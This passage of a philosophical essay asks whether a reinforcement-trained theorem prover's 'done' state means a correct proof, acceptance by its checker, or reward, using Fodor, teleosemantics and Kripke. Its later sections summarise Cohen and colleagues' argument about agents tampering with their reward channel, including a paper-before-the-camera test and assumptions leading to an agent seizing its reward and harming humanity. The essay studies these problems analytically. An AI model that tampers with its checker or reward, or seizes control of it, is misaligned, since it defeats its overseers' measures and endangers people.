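| Sees the verdict | The model ignores the message | no | no |
| Judges first | The new checker accepts only invalid proofs | yes | no |
| Judges first | The model ignores the features | no | no |

Replacing the checker has opposite effects on the two models. In the model that judges first, the state still responds to correct proofs, regardless of what the new program accepts. Acceptance seems to depend on correctness, so the theory appears to give *correct* as the content.

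This depends on "acceptance" meaning acceptance by whatever program is in place. If it means acceptance by the original program, replacing the checker changes nothing, because the original program would still accept the same proofs. We also can't vary which proofs are correct, because a correct proof could not have been incorrect. We can then break only the link from the features to "done", which stops both properties from having any effect.

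The dependence then runs both ways, as it does for jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and called jade. If jadeite had not triggered someone's symbol for jade, nephrite would not have either, and vice versa. Neither law is more basic, so the symbol can't mean either mineral. It can't mean *jade* under Fodor's conditions either, because the link from jade would fail if the link from either mineral did. Still, people who talked about jade were surely talking about something. The lack of a content for "done" under this theory is therefore weak evidence that the state has none.

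The features themselves are a third candidate. The model came to respond to them because accepted proofs had them, so we might express this content as *resembles what was accepted*. If correct proofs started to come in an unfamiliar style, they might no longer turn "done" on, but texts in the familiar style would. If the model did not respond to the features, correct proofs would not turn "done" on either. By Fodor's test, resemblance is therefore more basic than correctness, and the same reasoning makes it more basic than acceptance by the original checker.

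This candidate doesn't settle the original question in favour of acceptance. In training, the checker accepted all the correct proofs and no others, so resembling the accepted proofs is the same as resembling the correct ones. The candidate also brings back the disjunction problem. The model must sometimes have turned "done" on for a plausible proof that the checker then rejected. If the content is only resemblance, those were not mistakes, because the proofs looked right. If the features are the only route to "done", the robustness requirement would exclude this content, but it would leave the state with no content, as it did for the message.

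The checker shaped this model by determining which features were rewarded. Fodor's third condition excludes that influence because it lies in the past. Cummins gives an example in which this exclusion seems wrong. A tribe needs mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise catching shrews. A child called Broomhilda has never seen a mouse and couldn't tell one from a shrew, but she knows that only mice work in the potion. Cummins holds that her symbol means *mouse*, even though neither animal's link to the symbol is more fundamental than the other's. Developers use a checker in much the same way, as practice for the correct proofs they want. The parallel is imperfect because Broomhilda knows what the practice is for, and the model may not.

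### Tampering, electrodes and drugs

A brain surgeon's electrode, or perhaps a drug, could trigger someone's symbol for dogs even if dogs didn't. Adams and Aizawa argued in 1994 that this threatens the whole theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If almost any brain event can be produced artificially, almost every symbol has some cause that doesn't depend on its supposed meaning, and the second condition almost never holds.

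Tampering, like an electrode, turns a state on by an improper route, but in the model that sees the verdict it works through the message. If the model ignored the message, overwriting the checker would no longer turn "done" on. Tampering therefore depends on the law about the message but not on any law about correctness, so it counts only against the content *correct*. The equivalent of an electrode is an engineer who writes a value directly into the model's memory while it runs. That would turn "done" on whether or not the model responded to messages, so it counts against every candidate equally.

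Counting only causes that have occurred would exclude the electrode and the tampering, since most people never have an electrode in their heads and the model never tampered with anything in training. Some versions of the second condition suggest this defence by referring to things that *actually* cause the symbol. But Fodor's theory deals in laws, which can hold without instances, as the unicorn example requires. The defence would also discard the unreached cases that were meant to separate correctness from acceptance. And it would not rescue *correct* in the model that sees the verdict, because the message occurred millions of times and its effect doesn't depend on correctness.

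### Whether validity can be a cause

All these tests require that correctness can figure in a causal law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* notes that any causal theory of meaning has trouble with abstract objects. The addition function, for example, has no causal effects. If validity has none either, *correct* fails Fodor's first condition and the later ones don't matter.

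Validity is a better candidate for a causal law than the addition function, because it is a property of texts, and texts in a computer's memory have effects. The checker reliably responds to validity, and this regularity supports counterfactuals as a law of geology does. If the model had written a valid proof instead of an invalid one, the checker would have accepted it, other things being equal.

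Fodor's defence of mental properties suggests a reply to the objection that only a text's characters have a causal role and its validity adds nothing. Rønning reports him as arguing that if mental properties have no causal role, then neither do the properties of any science above physics, such as being a mountain. Someone who accepts this argument has little reason to deny validity a causal role. Validity does differ from a mountain's height, because it follows from the text's characters with mathematical necessity. But the law needs only a comparison between different texts, and we can make that comparison without supposing that a valid text is invalid.

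If the reply fails, that favours acceptance in only one of the two models. The message "accepted" is a physical event, so it can cause things whatever we decide about validity. For a model that judges first, acceptance by the original program means that the program would return a certain result if someone ran it on the text. That is also a mathematical fact, so it is no better a candidate for a cause than validity.

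Defenders of causal theories usually say that words for abstract things get their meaning in some other way, perhaps from their connections with other words. For the model, this might mean checking whether it goes on to use a "done" lemma as a premise. Fodor could not easily say this, because he thought that if a symbol's meaning depended on its connections with all the others, no two minds would share a meaning unless they shared all those connections.

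### Whether the dependence presupposes meaning

The most common charge against the theory is circularity. Fodor wanted to explain meaning without using any notion of meaning, so the dependences between laws can't themselves be explained by meaning. But the natural explanation of why foxes can trigger a certain brain event only because dogs can is that the event means *dog* and people mistake foxes for dogs, which explains the dependence by the meaning. The charge is easiest to see in a recent restatement of the theory, Uslu's *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory* (2024), which describes the basic connection between thing and symbol as a "semantic relation".

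Putnam illustrates the objection with the word "soldier". Real soldiers prompt the word, and so do people pretending to be soldiers. Fodor needs the counterfactual "if pretenders didn't prompt the word, soldiers wouldn't either" to be false. But if pretenders didn't prompt the word, the most likely reason would be that it meant something else, and then soldiers wouldn't prompt it either. To avoid this, we would have to imagine a much stranger world in which people could infallibly spot a pretender.

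Fodor answered a similar objection from Boghossian by counting changes. We must make two changes to reach a world where people apply "water" only to XYZ. We have to make the two liquids distinguishable, and we have to change people's disposition to use the word for whatever is the same kind of stuff as their local samples. We need only the first change to reach a world where they apply it only to water. Fodor said that we can count the disposition as a difference without calling it an intention, though it may be one. Boghossian replied that the physical changes may be unequal. If a slight alteration to the nose made XYZ stink, the world where people pick out only XYZ might be physically nearer than the one where they pick out only water, and the theory would give the wrong meaning.

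The best reply to the charge of circularity is to explain the dependence by its mechanism. Foxes trigger the symbol because they look like dogs, and we can describe that look and its effects without saying what the symbol means. A trained model suits this reply unusually well, since engineers can remove the message or replace the checker and record whether "done" still comes on, all without knowing what the state means. In the model that sees the verdict, though, such a mechanism explains the dependence that makes "done" mean *accepted*.

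The result would be different for a model that regularly gives the checker a few proofs the model has already found to be invalid, and stops responding to the message "accepted" whenever one of them passes. If someone broke the link between correctness and acceptance, the link between acceptance and "done" would soon break too. The dependence would then favour correctness, at least if Fodor's third condition allowed for the short delay. Nothing in the running example would have trained the model to behave this way, because its checker never accepted an invalid proof during training.

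## Content from selection history (teleosemantics)

Fodor's theory excludes the past, but when a model judges its proof before the verdict, the checker can influence it only through past updates. Teleosemantic theories use that past to determine content. They hold that a state's content depends on functions, usually those of the mechanisms that produce or use the state. On the standard account, a thing has the function of doing what earlier things of its type did that led selection to preserve the type. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping kept animals with hearts alive.

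Philosophers call this the etiological theory of functions, etiology being the study of causes. Under this theory, a thing can have a function it can't perform. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a malfunctioning pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. The same idea explains how a representation can be wrong. If a mechanism has the function of turning a state on when a dog is present, the state means *dog* even when a fox turns it on, because responding to foxes isn't what preserved the mechanism.

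A mechanism can also fail most of the time without losing its function. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger, and other beavers dive for cover. Even if most slaps were false alarms, a slap could still mean *danger*, as long as the habit survived because it occasionally helped beavers escape a real predator.

Reinforcement learning differs from natural selection because it alters a single model and nothing reproduces. But many teleosemantic theories allow other kinds of selection. David Papineau includes learning, Dretske included conditioning, and Justin Garson has argued that a process counts as selection if it retains some things and not others. Training meets this standard because each update strengthens some of the model's dispositions and weakens others. Developers also select when they choose a checker or decide which model to release, but the update is the simpler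 case.

### The frog and the fly

Frogs snap at any small, dark thing that moves past them. To keep the example simple, philosophers usually assume that most such things were flies where frogs evolved. A state in the frog's visual system triggers the snap. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the state means *fly*, but not if it means *small, dark, moving thing*.

Fodor objected that selection history can't determine whether the frog represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If snapping at flies helped frogs survive, and flies and small, dark, moving things always occurred together, then snapping at small, dark, moving things helped just as much. We can describe the mechanism's function either way, and if the content depends on which description we choose, it isn't a fact about the frog.

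In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez derives a version of this result for an imaginary creature that eats any orange, round thing it finds. Most of these things are peaches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it eats 90 peaches, which each add one unit of fitness, and 10 harmful objects, which each subtract one. If we call its mechanism a peach detector, it has 90 successes and 10 false alarms, for a total of 90 − 10 = 80. If we call it a detector of orange, round things, it has 100 successes worth an average of 0.8 units, which also totals 80. The two descriptions differ only in whether eating the 10 harmful objects counts as an error.

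The trained model is an even harder case, because the same events in its training history count as errors whether "done" is described as a detector of correct proofs or of accepted ones.

### Pumping and thumping

The usual reply to Fodor relies on Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* something and selection *for* a property. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, explains it with Sober's example of a child's toy, a cylinder with two perforated layers inside, the lower of which has smaller holes. The toy contains small red balls, medium blue ones and large yellow ones. After some shaking, only the red balls reach the bottom. There has been selection of red balls, but selection for being small, because a small blue ball would also have reached the bottom and a large red one would not.

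Hearts both pump and thump. Pumping helped animals survive and thumping did not, so hearts were selected only for pumping. Two properties can therefore always occur together and still have different roles in selection, if only one of them is a cause.

Most philosophers accept this much, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but it doesn't settle what the frog's state means. Goode and Griffiths and Karen Neander argued in 1995 that both properties were causes, rather than side effects like thumping. Frogs caught their food by responding to small, dark, moving things, and the food kept them alive because it was nutritious.

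Neander gives the example of a gene that alters an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can live on higher ground, where it finds better pasture, stays healthier and has more young. Each step helped to preserve the gene, so there was selection for all of them. A theory that takes content from function therefore needs a further way to choose among the steps.

### What one update depends on

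Training might seem to be simpler, with reward as the pumping and correctness as the thumping. In the update formula for the running example, let R be the recorded reward, either 1 or −1, let C be whether the proof is correct, and let W = αR be the resulting weight on the gradient. A positive weight makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative weight makes it less likely. Then

P(W | R, C) = P(W | R)

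for every combination of R and C that has some chance of occurring. Once we know the recorded reward, finding out whether the proof is correct doesn't change the weight we should expect. (The gradient also depends on the text, and correct texts differ from incorrect ones, but the gradient doesn't determine whether the answer becomes more or less likely.)

Suppose that 40% of submissions are correct. Leaving aside tampering and escape, the possibilities are as follows.

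| Proof | Recorded reward | Chance per submission | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.4 | α |
| Correct | −1 | 0 | – |
| Incorrect (the bug proof) | 1 | 10⁻¹² | α |
| Incorrect (any other) | −1 | just under 0.6 | −α |

Every submission with a reward of 1 gets weight α, whether or not its proof is correct. Incorrect proofs get α if they are rewarded, as the bug proof is, and −α otherwise. The reward therefore "screens off" correctness from the update, but not vice versa. If content follows whatever the update depends on, "done" seems to mean *rewarded*.

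But the asymmetry comes entirely from the bug proof. Without that row, correctness and reward coincide, and each screens off the other. In nearly every run the bug proof never appears, so the training record shows no asymmetry. We know about the asymmetry only because we know what the algorithm would do with a proof it never received. The argument therefore relies on an unreached case, although it seemed to rely on history alone.

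The argument also proves too much. The reward screens off acceptance by the original checker just as it screens off correctness, so the argument would rule out *accepted by the original checker* as the content along with *correct*. By the same reasoning, a frog's state would be about its blood rather than about flies, because once nutrients are in the blood, it makes no difference to the frog's survival whether they came from a fly.

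Similar difficulties arise in biology. Robert Brandon used screening off to reconstruct an argument that natural selection acts at the level of the organism, but Hitchcock (1997) argues in *Screening-off and Visibility to Selection* that the reconstruction fails.

The comparison with thumping fails too. Pumping screens off thumping from survival because thumping is a side effect that never contributed to pumping, whereas correctness did contribute to acceptance. An earlier cause and a side effect can both lose their connection with the outcome once we hold the intermediate step fixed, so we can't use screening off to determine whether correctness is a cause or a side effect.

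### Correctness as the explanation of acceptance

A mathematician who asks why Lean accepted a proof would normally be satisfied to hear that the proof was valid. If the model had written an invalid proof, the checker would almost certainly have rejected it, and the update would have made that answer less likely. So if validity can be a cause, it was one of the causes of what training preserved. A full explanation of why "done" came to respond as it does would start with correct proofs rather than numbers in a log.

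Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* turns this kind of reasoning into a theory of content. The theory starts with the properties that explain why using a state succeeded in the past. The state's content is whichever of these properties best explains why the others occur together. For example, honeybees fetch water to cool their hives. The substance they fetch is liquid, evaporates, and cools. Being H₂O explains all of these properties, but none of them explains why the substance is H₂O. The bee's state therefore means *water*.

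Artiga suggests measuring how much a property explains partly by counting how many of the other properties it explains. In the ordinary case from the running example, correctness scores two because it explains both acceptance and the recorded reward, acceptance scores one because it explains only the reward, and the reward scores zero. So "done" means *correct*, and the bug proof would make it false.

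The result depends on correctness being on the list. Artiga takes the list from the least detailed explanation of past success, a notion of Ruth Millikan's that is meant to leave out background conditions. To explain why submitting a proof earned a reward, it may be enough to say that the checker accepted it. A defender of *correct* has to show that this explanation leaves out something important, and not merely an earlier cause.

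A rival explanation is that the checker accepted the proof because its code permits every step. This covers every proof the checker would accept, while validity covers all but the bug proof. A defender could reply that the code permits those steps because its programmers wrote it to follow the rules of logic, which makes validity the deeper explanation. That seems right for the ten million submissions, although it relies on the programmers' intentions as well as on the proofs.

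Martínez avoids choosing between the properties by taking the content of a simple state to be a whole cluster of them, plus the mechanism that keeps them together. For the creature that eats orange, round things, the cluster is roughly what we call a peach, and the mechanism is the reproduction of peaches. For the model, the checker and the log keep the properties together, so "done" would mean something like *correct, accepted and rewarded proof*. The bug proof would have most of the cluster, and it is unclear whether that is enough. Artiga objects that Martínez cannot exclude nearer causes, such as light on the retina. If a model runs the checker as it works, the message "accepted" would also be part of the cluster.

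### Theories that look to the user

In Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on the mechanism that uses it, which she calls its consumer. The state means whatever had to be true for its use to succeed on the past occasions when that use helped preserve the mechanism. The frog's prey-catching system fed the frog only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the state it uses means *frog food*.

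This approach gives a good reason to exclude nearer causes from the content. We hold fixed that the state is on and ask, as Artiga puts it, what else explained the success. Light on the frog's retina helped to produce the state but did nothing further to feed the frog, so it isn't part of the content. By the same test, "done" doesn't mean that the message "accepted" has appeared, even in a model that relies on the message. The user of "done" is whatever part of the model stops work and submits the proof. Once "done" was on, the submission succeeded because the proof was going to pass the final check, and it was going to pass because it was correct.

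Both facts belong to the explanation, and so do others. For a snap to help a frog, the fly also had to be free of poison and predators had to be absent. Martínez argues that Millikan's theory tends to shift content towards whatever is good for the animal. The same reasoning shifts the content of "done" towards *whatever earns a reward*, since submitting a correct proof would not have helped if the log had failed to record it.

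Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how odd the results can be. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that the state represents something like *fewer snorf this way*. Pietroski replies that a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and that the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Carolyn Price defends Millikan, arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than enjoying red.

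A theorem prover may have no information about the log that records its rewards. Anyone who finds it implausible that the kimu represent snorf should therefore find it equally implausible that "done" represents a log entry. But correctness also differs from red, which directly causes the kimu's state. In a model that judges first, features of the text directly cause "done", and those features went with a reward because of correctness.

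According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most work in this field concerns belief-like states, but Papineau's theory begins with desires. In his theory, a desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for producing, and beliefs then get their content from desires much as they do in success semantics.

Selection thus supplies the basic desires that Whyte's theory needed. For the model, the question becomes what selection favoured its goal for. "Done" means *correct* if selection favoured the goal for producing correct proofs, and *will be rewarded* if it favoured the goal for producing rewards. But the goal produced correct proofs, which produced acceptance, which produced rewards, another chain like the antelope's. People may want sex and not babies, although babies matter more to fitness. A model could similarly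 want correct proofs even though only rewards determined its updates. Papineau accepts that content may be indeterminate in animals without separate beliefs and desires, and it isn't obvious that a theorem prover has separate ones.

### Theories that look to the producer

Neander instead holds that a state represents what the mechanism producing it was selected for responding to. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that a mechanism has. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and motion but not to nutritional value, so on this view its state means *small, dark, moving thing*. The frog therefore isn't mistaken when it snaps at a pellet, though it would be if brain damage led it to snap at an experimenter's hand.

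Neander adds a condition about means and ends to explain why a visual state is about a chair and not the light from it. Suppose selection favoured a system for producing a state R in response to a distal thing C and also in response to something nearer, Prox-C. The content of R is C, and not Prox-C, if selection favoured the response to Prox-C "because this was a means to its producing Rs in response to Cs", and the reverse isn't true. We respond to chairs by responding to light, not the other way round.

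A model that sees the verdict fits this condition well. It responds to correct proofs by responding to the message "accepted", not the other way round. If training favoured both responses, "done" means *correct*, and both the bug proof and tampering would cause errors. Asymmetric dependence gave *accepted* for the same model because Fodor asked which causal link would survive without the other, whereas Neander asks which response was a means to the other.

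The condition compares only causes of the state, so the reward, which comes after "done", can't be something that "done" was a response to. This answers the objection that responding to the message was useful only because it predicted the reward, and so was really a means to getting the reward. A more serious worry is that the condition may not settle how far back in the chain of causes the content lies. The model's sound reasoning caused it to write a correct proof, so "done" might be a response to that reasoning by means of the proof. Philosophers including Dretske and Schulte have proposed other ways of fixing how distal a content should be.

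The condition doesn't help with a model that judges before the checker runs. "Done" can't be a response to acceptance that hasn't happened yet, so the condition has no nearer response to acceptance to rule out.

Neander's condition can't decide between correctness and the features of the text that cause the state. Artiga distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy, horizontal and vertical. In the horizontal kind, the candidates are different steps along a chain of causes, like a chair and the light from it. In the vertical kind, they are different properties of the same thing, like being small and being nutritious. Neander's condition applies to the horizontal kind. The choice between a proof's validity and its recognisable features is vertical, because both are properties of one text and the validity doesn't cause the features as a chair causes a pattern of light.

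The frog is then the better comparison. If "done" responds to features that usually accompany validity rather than to validity itself, then on Neander's theory it means something like *proof with these features*. This is close to *resembles what was accepted*, which also came up under asymmetric dependence. If the bug proof had the features, "done" would be true of it. But if a model really checked each step, its state would respond to validity itself, at least up to the limits of its checking.

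### The counterfactuals inside "selection for"

In history-based theories, a mechanism's content depends on which of its effects preserved it, and only actual events can have done that. Content therefore doesn't depend directly on what would have happened if the model had submitted the bug proof, and we don't have to decide which unreached cases matter. But a chance copy of the model's parameters would have no history and therefore no contents, unless we define functions without history, as Nanay (2014) proposes in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*.

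Claims about what something was selected for again depend on counterfactuals. Saying that the toy selected balls for being small implies something about what it would do with large red balls, even if there were none. The corresponding claims about training concern two cases outside the training history in the running example. The update would make a valid proof less likely if a computer crash had changed its reward to −1, and it would make the bug proof more likely.

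Artiga argues that Sober's test still can't single out one content. The test separates causes from non-causes by changing one property while keeping the rest of the set-up, and the outcome to be explained, the same. In the frog's case, every candidate was a cause. If flies had not been dark, or had not been nutritious, frogs would have died out or evolved a different visual system.

Some teleosemanticists therefore ask what frogs would have evolved to detect if the two properties had not occurred together. Artiga replies that the answer depends on facts that shouldn't affect what a frog represents now, such as how fast some other animal is. If flies had lacked a certain protein, for example, frogs might have evolved to catch other animals that contained it, unless those animals were too fast or too poisonous to be worth catching.

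The ambitious question has a clearer answer for a trained model. If the checker had accepted different texts, training would probably have produced a state that responded to those texts, whether or not they were correct. This favours *accepted* as the state's content. But if the log had recorded different rewards, training would have followed those rewards, which favours *rewarded* even more strongly.

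Goode and Griffiths showed that, by this reasoning, the frog's state means *fitness-enhancing thing*, and so does every other state that evolved by natural selection. If flies had not improved fitness, frogs would not have evolved to catch them, and if something else had improved fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch that. In the same way, every state that reinforcement preserved would mean *this leads to reward*, whether the model proves theorems or plays chess. Reward is a specific number that the algorithm uses, whereas fitness summarises many different effects, so reward is a better candidate for a cause. But nobody disputes that reward was a cause.

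Mark Rowlands discussed a related difficulty called transparency. Suppose a mechanism has the function of representing Fs, and something is F if and only if it is G, in counterfactual cases as well as actual ones. The objection is that we can then replace F with G in the statement of the function, although a belief about Fs need not be a belief about Gs.

In the running example, "a proof is correct if and only if the original checker accepts it" was true of every submission, but it fails for the bug proof, which was never submitted. So under this objection, we can't replace *correct* with *accepted*. If the checker had been perfect, we could make the replacement, even though training would have produced the same parameters. So a case that training never reached can affect how we may state a function, even if it had no effect on the mechanism.

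Rowlands's own solution assigns the competing contents to the mechanism and the whole animal. The mechanism's algorithmic function determines what the mechanism represents, and its organismic function determines what the animal represents. The frog's visual system might represent small, dark, moving things while the frog represents flies. Similarly, a detector inside the model could represent features of a text while the model as a whole represents something else. This would not settle whether the model represents correctness or acceptance, since both are candidates for the content of the whole model.

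### How the argument goes for language models

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses Nicholas Shea's history-based account to decide what task a language model performs. On this account, behaviour succeeds when it produces the kind of outcome that stabilised the behaviour in the past. For language models, the stabilising process is training.

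Suppose a model answers "Warsaw" when someone asks for the capital of Poland. Poland then moves its capital to Kraków, but for a while hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" is now a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but still a success if the task is to predict the word that people are most likely to write next.

Williams argues that the answer depends on the training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. This procedure does not penalize the most likely continuation for being false, so the task is prediction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings serve as the reward. Williams holds that this process selects against unsuitable answers "in virtue of their semantic inappropriateness", so the model can acquire the task of answering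 truthfully.

The two parts of this argument lead to different conclusions about a proof checker. If the bug proof appeared, its invalidity would not affect training, which by the test for pre-training suggests that the task is to produce proofs the checker accepts. But the checker rejected millions of invalid proofs because they were invalid, which by the reasoning about human feedback suggests that the task is to produce correct proofs. Human feedback leads to the same conflict, since a rater who believes a false answer will reward it.

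A defender of Williams could say that the important difference is whether something evaluates the model's own answers. In pre-training, the text to be predicted exists before the model produces anything, and nothing checks whether the model's prediction is true. Raters and checkers do evaluate the answers, and their verdicts usually depend on the property we care about. This distinction seems fair, and it groups proof checkers with raters. However, it makes correctness a cause of what training preserved, not necessarily the only one.

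Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, reach a similar view by asking what makes a state a belief. A belief, unlike something merely imagined, is defective if it is false. They argue that an internal state of a model with only pre-training is defective only if it makes the model's predictions worse, so even an accurate world model inside it would not consist of beliefs. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can give the internal states the aim of being true, which is the standard beliefs must meet.

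Hofweber and colleagues concede that the connection to truth may not be close enough, because human feedback may tie the model to what the rater believes to be true. Similarly, training may tie a theorem prover's "done" to what the checker accepts. Hofweber and colleagues also point out that a camera would connect a model only to how things appear to the camera, and that philosophers have long raised the same doubt about human perception. If a fallible intermediate step prevented a state from being about the world, few of our own beliefs would be about the world either.

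## The view that nothing picks one content

The three theories disagree about what "done" means, and each requires a choice that its own principles don't settle, such as where to break a causal link or how far along a chain of causes to look. Perhaps nobody has found the right theory yet, or perhaps there is none to find, because no fact about the model makes "done" mean *correct* rather than *accepted*.

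### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke set out the best-known argument of this kind in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. We ask for 68 + 57, and they answer 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" they have always meant a different function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

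The person's past answers all fit both addition and quus, and if they meant quus, the right answer now is 5. The sceptic asks for any fact about the person's behaviour or mind that makes it true that they meant one function and not the other, not for a way to find out which one they meant.

The ten million submissions likewise do not determine which other texts count as "done". Twenty further texts can be sorted into finished and unfinished in 2²⁰ (about a million) ways, all of which fit the training record. Acceptance by the original checker is a more serious rival than quus, because a real program computes it and that program's verdicts shaped the model.

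It doesn't help to say that the person learned a rule, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together. Their word "count" also has only finitely many past uses, so the sceptic can reinterpret it in the same way. Discovering that the model compares each line of a proof with stored rules of inference wouldn't help either. The state that marks a line as following from the earlier ones could be about what does follow, or about what the checker lets through.

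The most natural reply appeals to dispositions. The person would have said 125 if anyone had asked, so they meant plus. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will give wrong answers to many sums, and if meaning followed dispositions, this person would be correctly computing some odd function. We would rather say that they mean plus and sometimes add incorrectly. But to set their mistakes aside, we must already know which function they mean.

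This objection is a problem for any simple use of the unreached cases. Engineers can find out how the model is disposed to treat the bug proof by giving it that proof.

| What happens | If "done" means *correct* | If "done" means *accepted by the original checker* |
|---|---|---|
| "Done" comes on | a mistake | a success |
| "Done" stays off | a success | a mistake |

Whichever result the test gives, the model could be representing either "is correct" or "passes the checker". The engineers can learn from the test what the model does, but not whether doing it is an error, which is what they wanted to know.

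Fodor replied to Kripke that science idealises all the time. Physicists, for example, use the ideal gas law without knowing everything that would happen if molecules had no size. This reply may help with sums too long for anyone to finish, or with proofs too long for the model to read. It doesn't help with the bug proof, which could be of ordinary length and which the model could read without any interference.

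A defender might instead count a response as an error if the model would withdraw it after checking further. But a model might withdraw a correct response when a user insists that it is wrong. Deciding which withdrawals are improvements raises the same circularity that Hattiangadi found in Whyte's repair.

Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, blames an assumption behind most theories of content, that thinking with a concept requires a disposition to satisfy some condition associated with it. Greenberg proposes instead that a thinker only has to be responsible to a standard, possibly one the thinker can't meet. "Done" could then be subject to the standard of correctness even if the model would always miss the bug proof. This allows for error, but we would still need to know what makes the model responsible to correctness when only a checker ever penalised it.

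Kripke's argument may also prove too much. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, calls this sort of indeterminacy catastrophic for any theory that leads to it, because it puts no limit on how someone may go on using a word. The developers' word "correct" would be as indeterminate as the model's state, so nobody could state the difference between a correct proof and an accepted one.

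Kripke's own solution was that we may say someone means plus as long as their answers agree often enough with those of their community. Mathematicians would reject the bug proof, so by their standard the model has made a mistake. But a community of models trained on the same checker might all accept it, and Kripke offered no further fact to decide between the two communities.

### The magic box

A more limited argument comes from research on reinforcement learning. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that learns its goal from observations. They conclude that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", where the message is the reward and the referent is whatever the developers use the reward to report.

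The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the main example, a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how good the world is. A camera films the box, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with either of two world models. On the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records.

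As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict every reward perfectly. By Bayes' rule,

P(distal | rewards) / P(proximal | rewards) = P(distal) / P(proximal)

so the agent's relative confidence in the two models stays where it started, however many rewards it collects. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that if the agent never interrupts the channel, we should call the two models "equally correct".

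The agent can break the tie by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which refutes the distal model. Someone could also change the number in the wire behind the camera, which would refute the camera model in favour of a nearer one. The four cases of the running example work the same way. The bug proof would refute the hypothesis that rewards follow correctness, tampering would refute the hypothesis that they follow the original checker, and an escape would refute the hypothesis that they follow whatever program is in place. The recorded reward is the only candidate left, as it was under Whyte's principle about basic desires.

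One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent would need a signal for this, perhaps from a button. It could then adopt the model "the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which fits all the data, old and new, perfectly. Developers who found the bug proof and penalised it would face a similar problem, since "accepted by the corrected checker" would fit everything the agent had observed. But each exception may make the proximal model more complicated, and Cohen would like researchers to study whether enough exceptions could make an agent ignore that model.

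### What the argument assumes

Cohen's follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, lists six assumptions, which lead from the ambiguity to a prediction that a sufficiently advanced agent would kill everyone:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of finding things out.
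3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model.
4. Experiments that separate the two models are cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

For the ambiguity to arise, an agent only has to form both hypotheses and not be strongly biased against either. The assumptions that it plans rationally and loses little by experimenting imply that it will test them. The last two assumptions concern whether it could seize control of its reward and keep it.

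Human-level hypotheses, rational planning and winning against weaker opponents describe an idealised, very capable agent, and there is no reason to expect every trained prover to have these abilities. Whether an agent has a bias, whether it can experiment without losing much and what its actions can achieve depend on the particular system and its surroundings, so we can ask about these for ordinary models too. Cohen thinks the assumption about bias fails for an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, because "Reward comes from winning at chess" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess games. A prover that has seen only formal mathematics would be like that agent, but one built from a language model that has read about Lean, servers and training logs would not be. Cohen predicts that most advanced agents will start from ready-made models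 of the real world.

The idealised agent also observes its own rewards, but a whole-proof model never receives its reward as an input. It has no record of rewards to explain, so it has no evidence for either hypothesis. Cohen's critics object more broadly that a trained agent can earn high rewards without trying to get any. Cohen grants this for chess but not for agents that must learn a new task as they go. An agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what earns points in each one. Proving theorems in a fixed formal system seems closer to chess.

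Cohen and his colleagues show that an agent's evidence may not tell it what its rewards indicate. This is a problem about knowledge, and even where all the assumptions hold, it doesn't quite show that nothing fixes content. One of the agent's world models is about a box and the other is about a camera, and the agent can test them against each other only because they already mean different things. Kripke's sceptic would deny that anything makes them mean different things.

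### Two tests for an unsettled theory

Bergman's view is a milder form of indeterminacy. If a theory of content leaves a state with several contents, the state may really have several. Bergman calls this position indeterminacy realism and defends it with the dispute about the frog. Philosophers disagree both about which theory is best and about which answer a good theory should give, *fly* or *small, dark, moving thing*, and none of them has a neutral way to decide. Yet nobody proposes that the frog represents distant helicopters. Bergman argues that the best explanation is that the frog's state has several contents, and different philosophers have noticed different ones.

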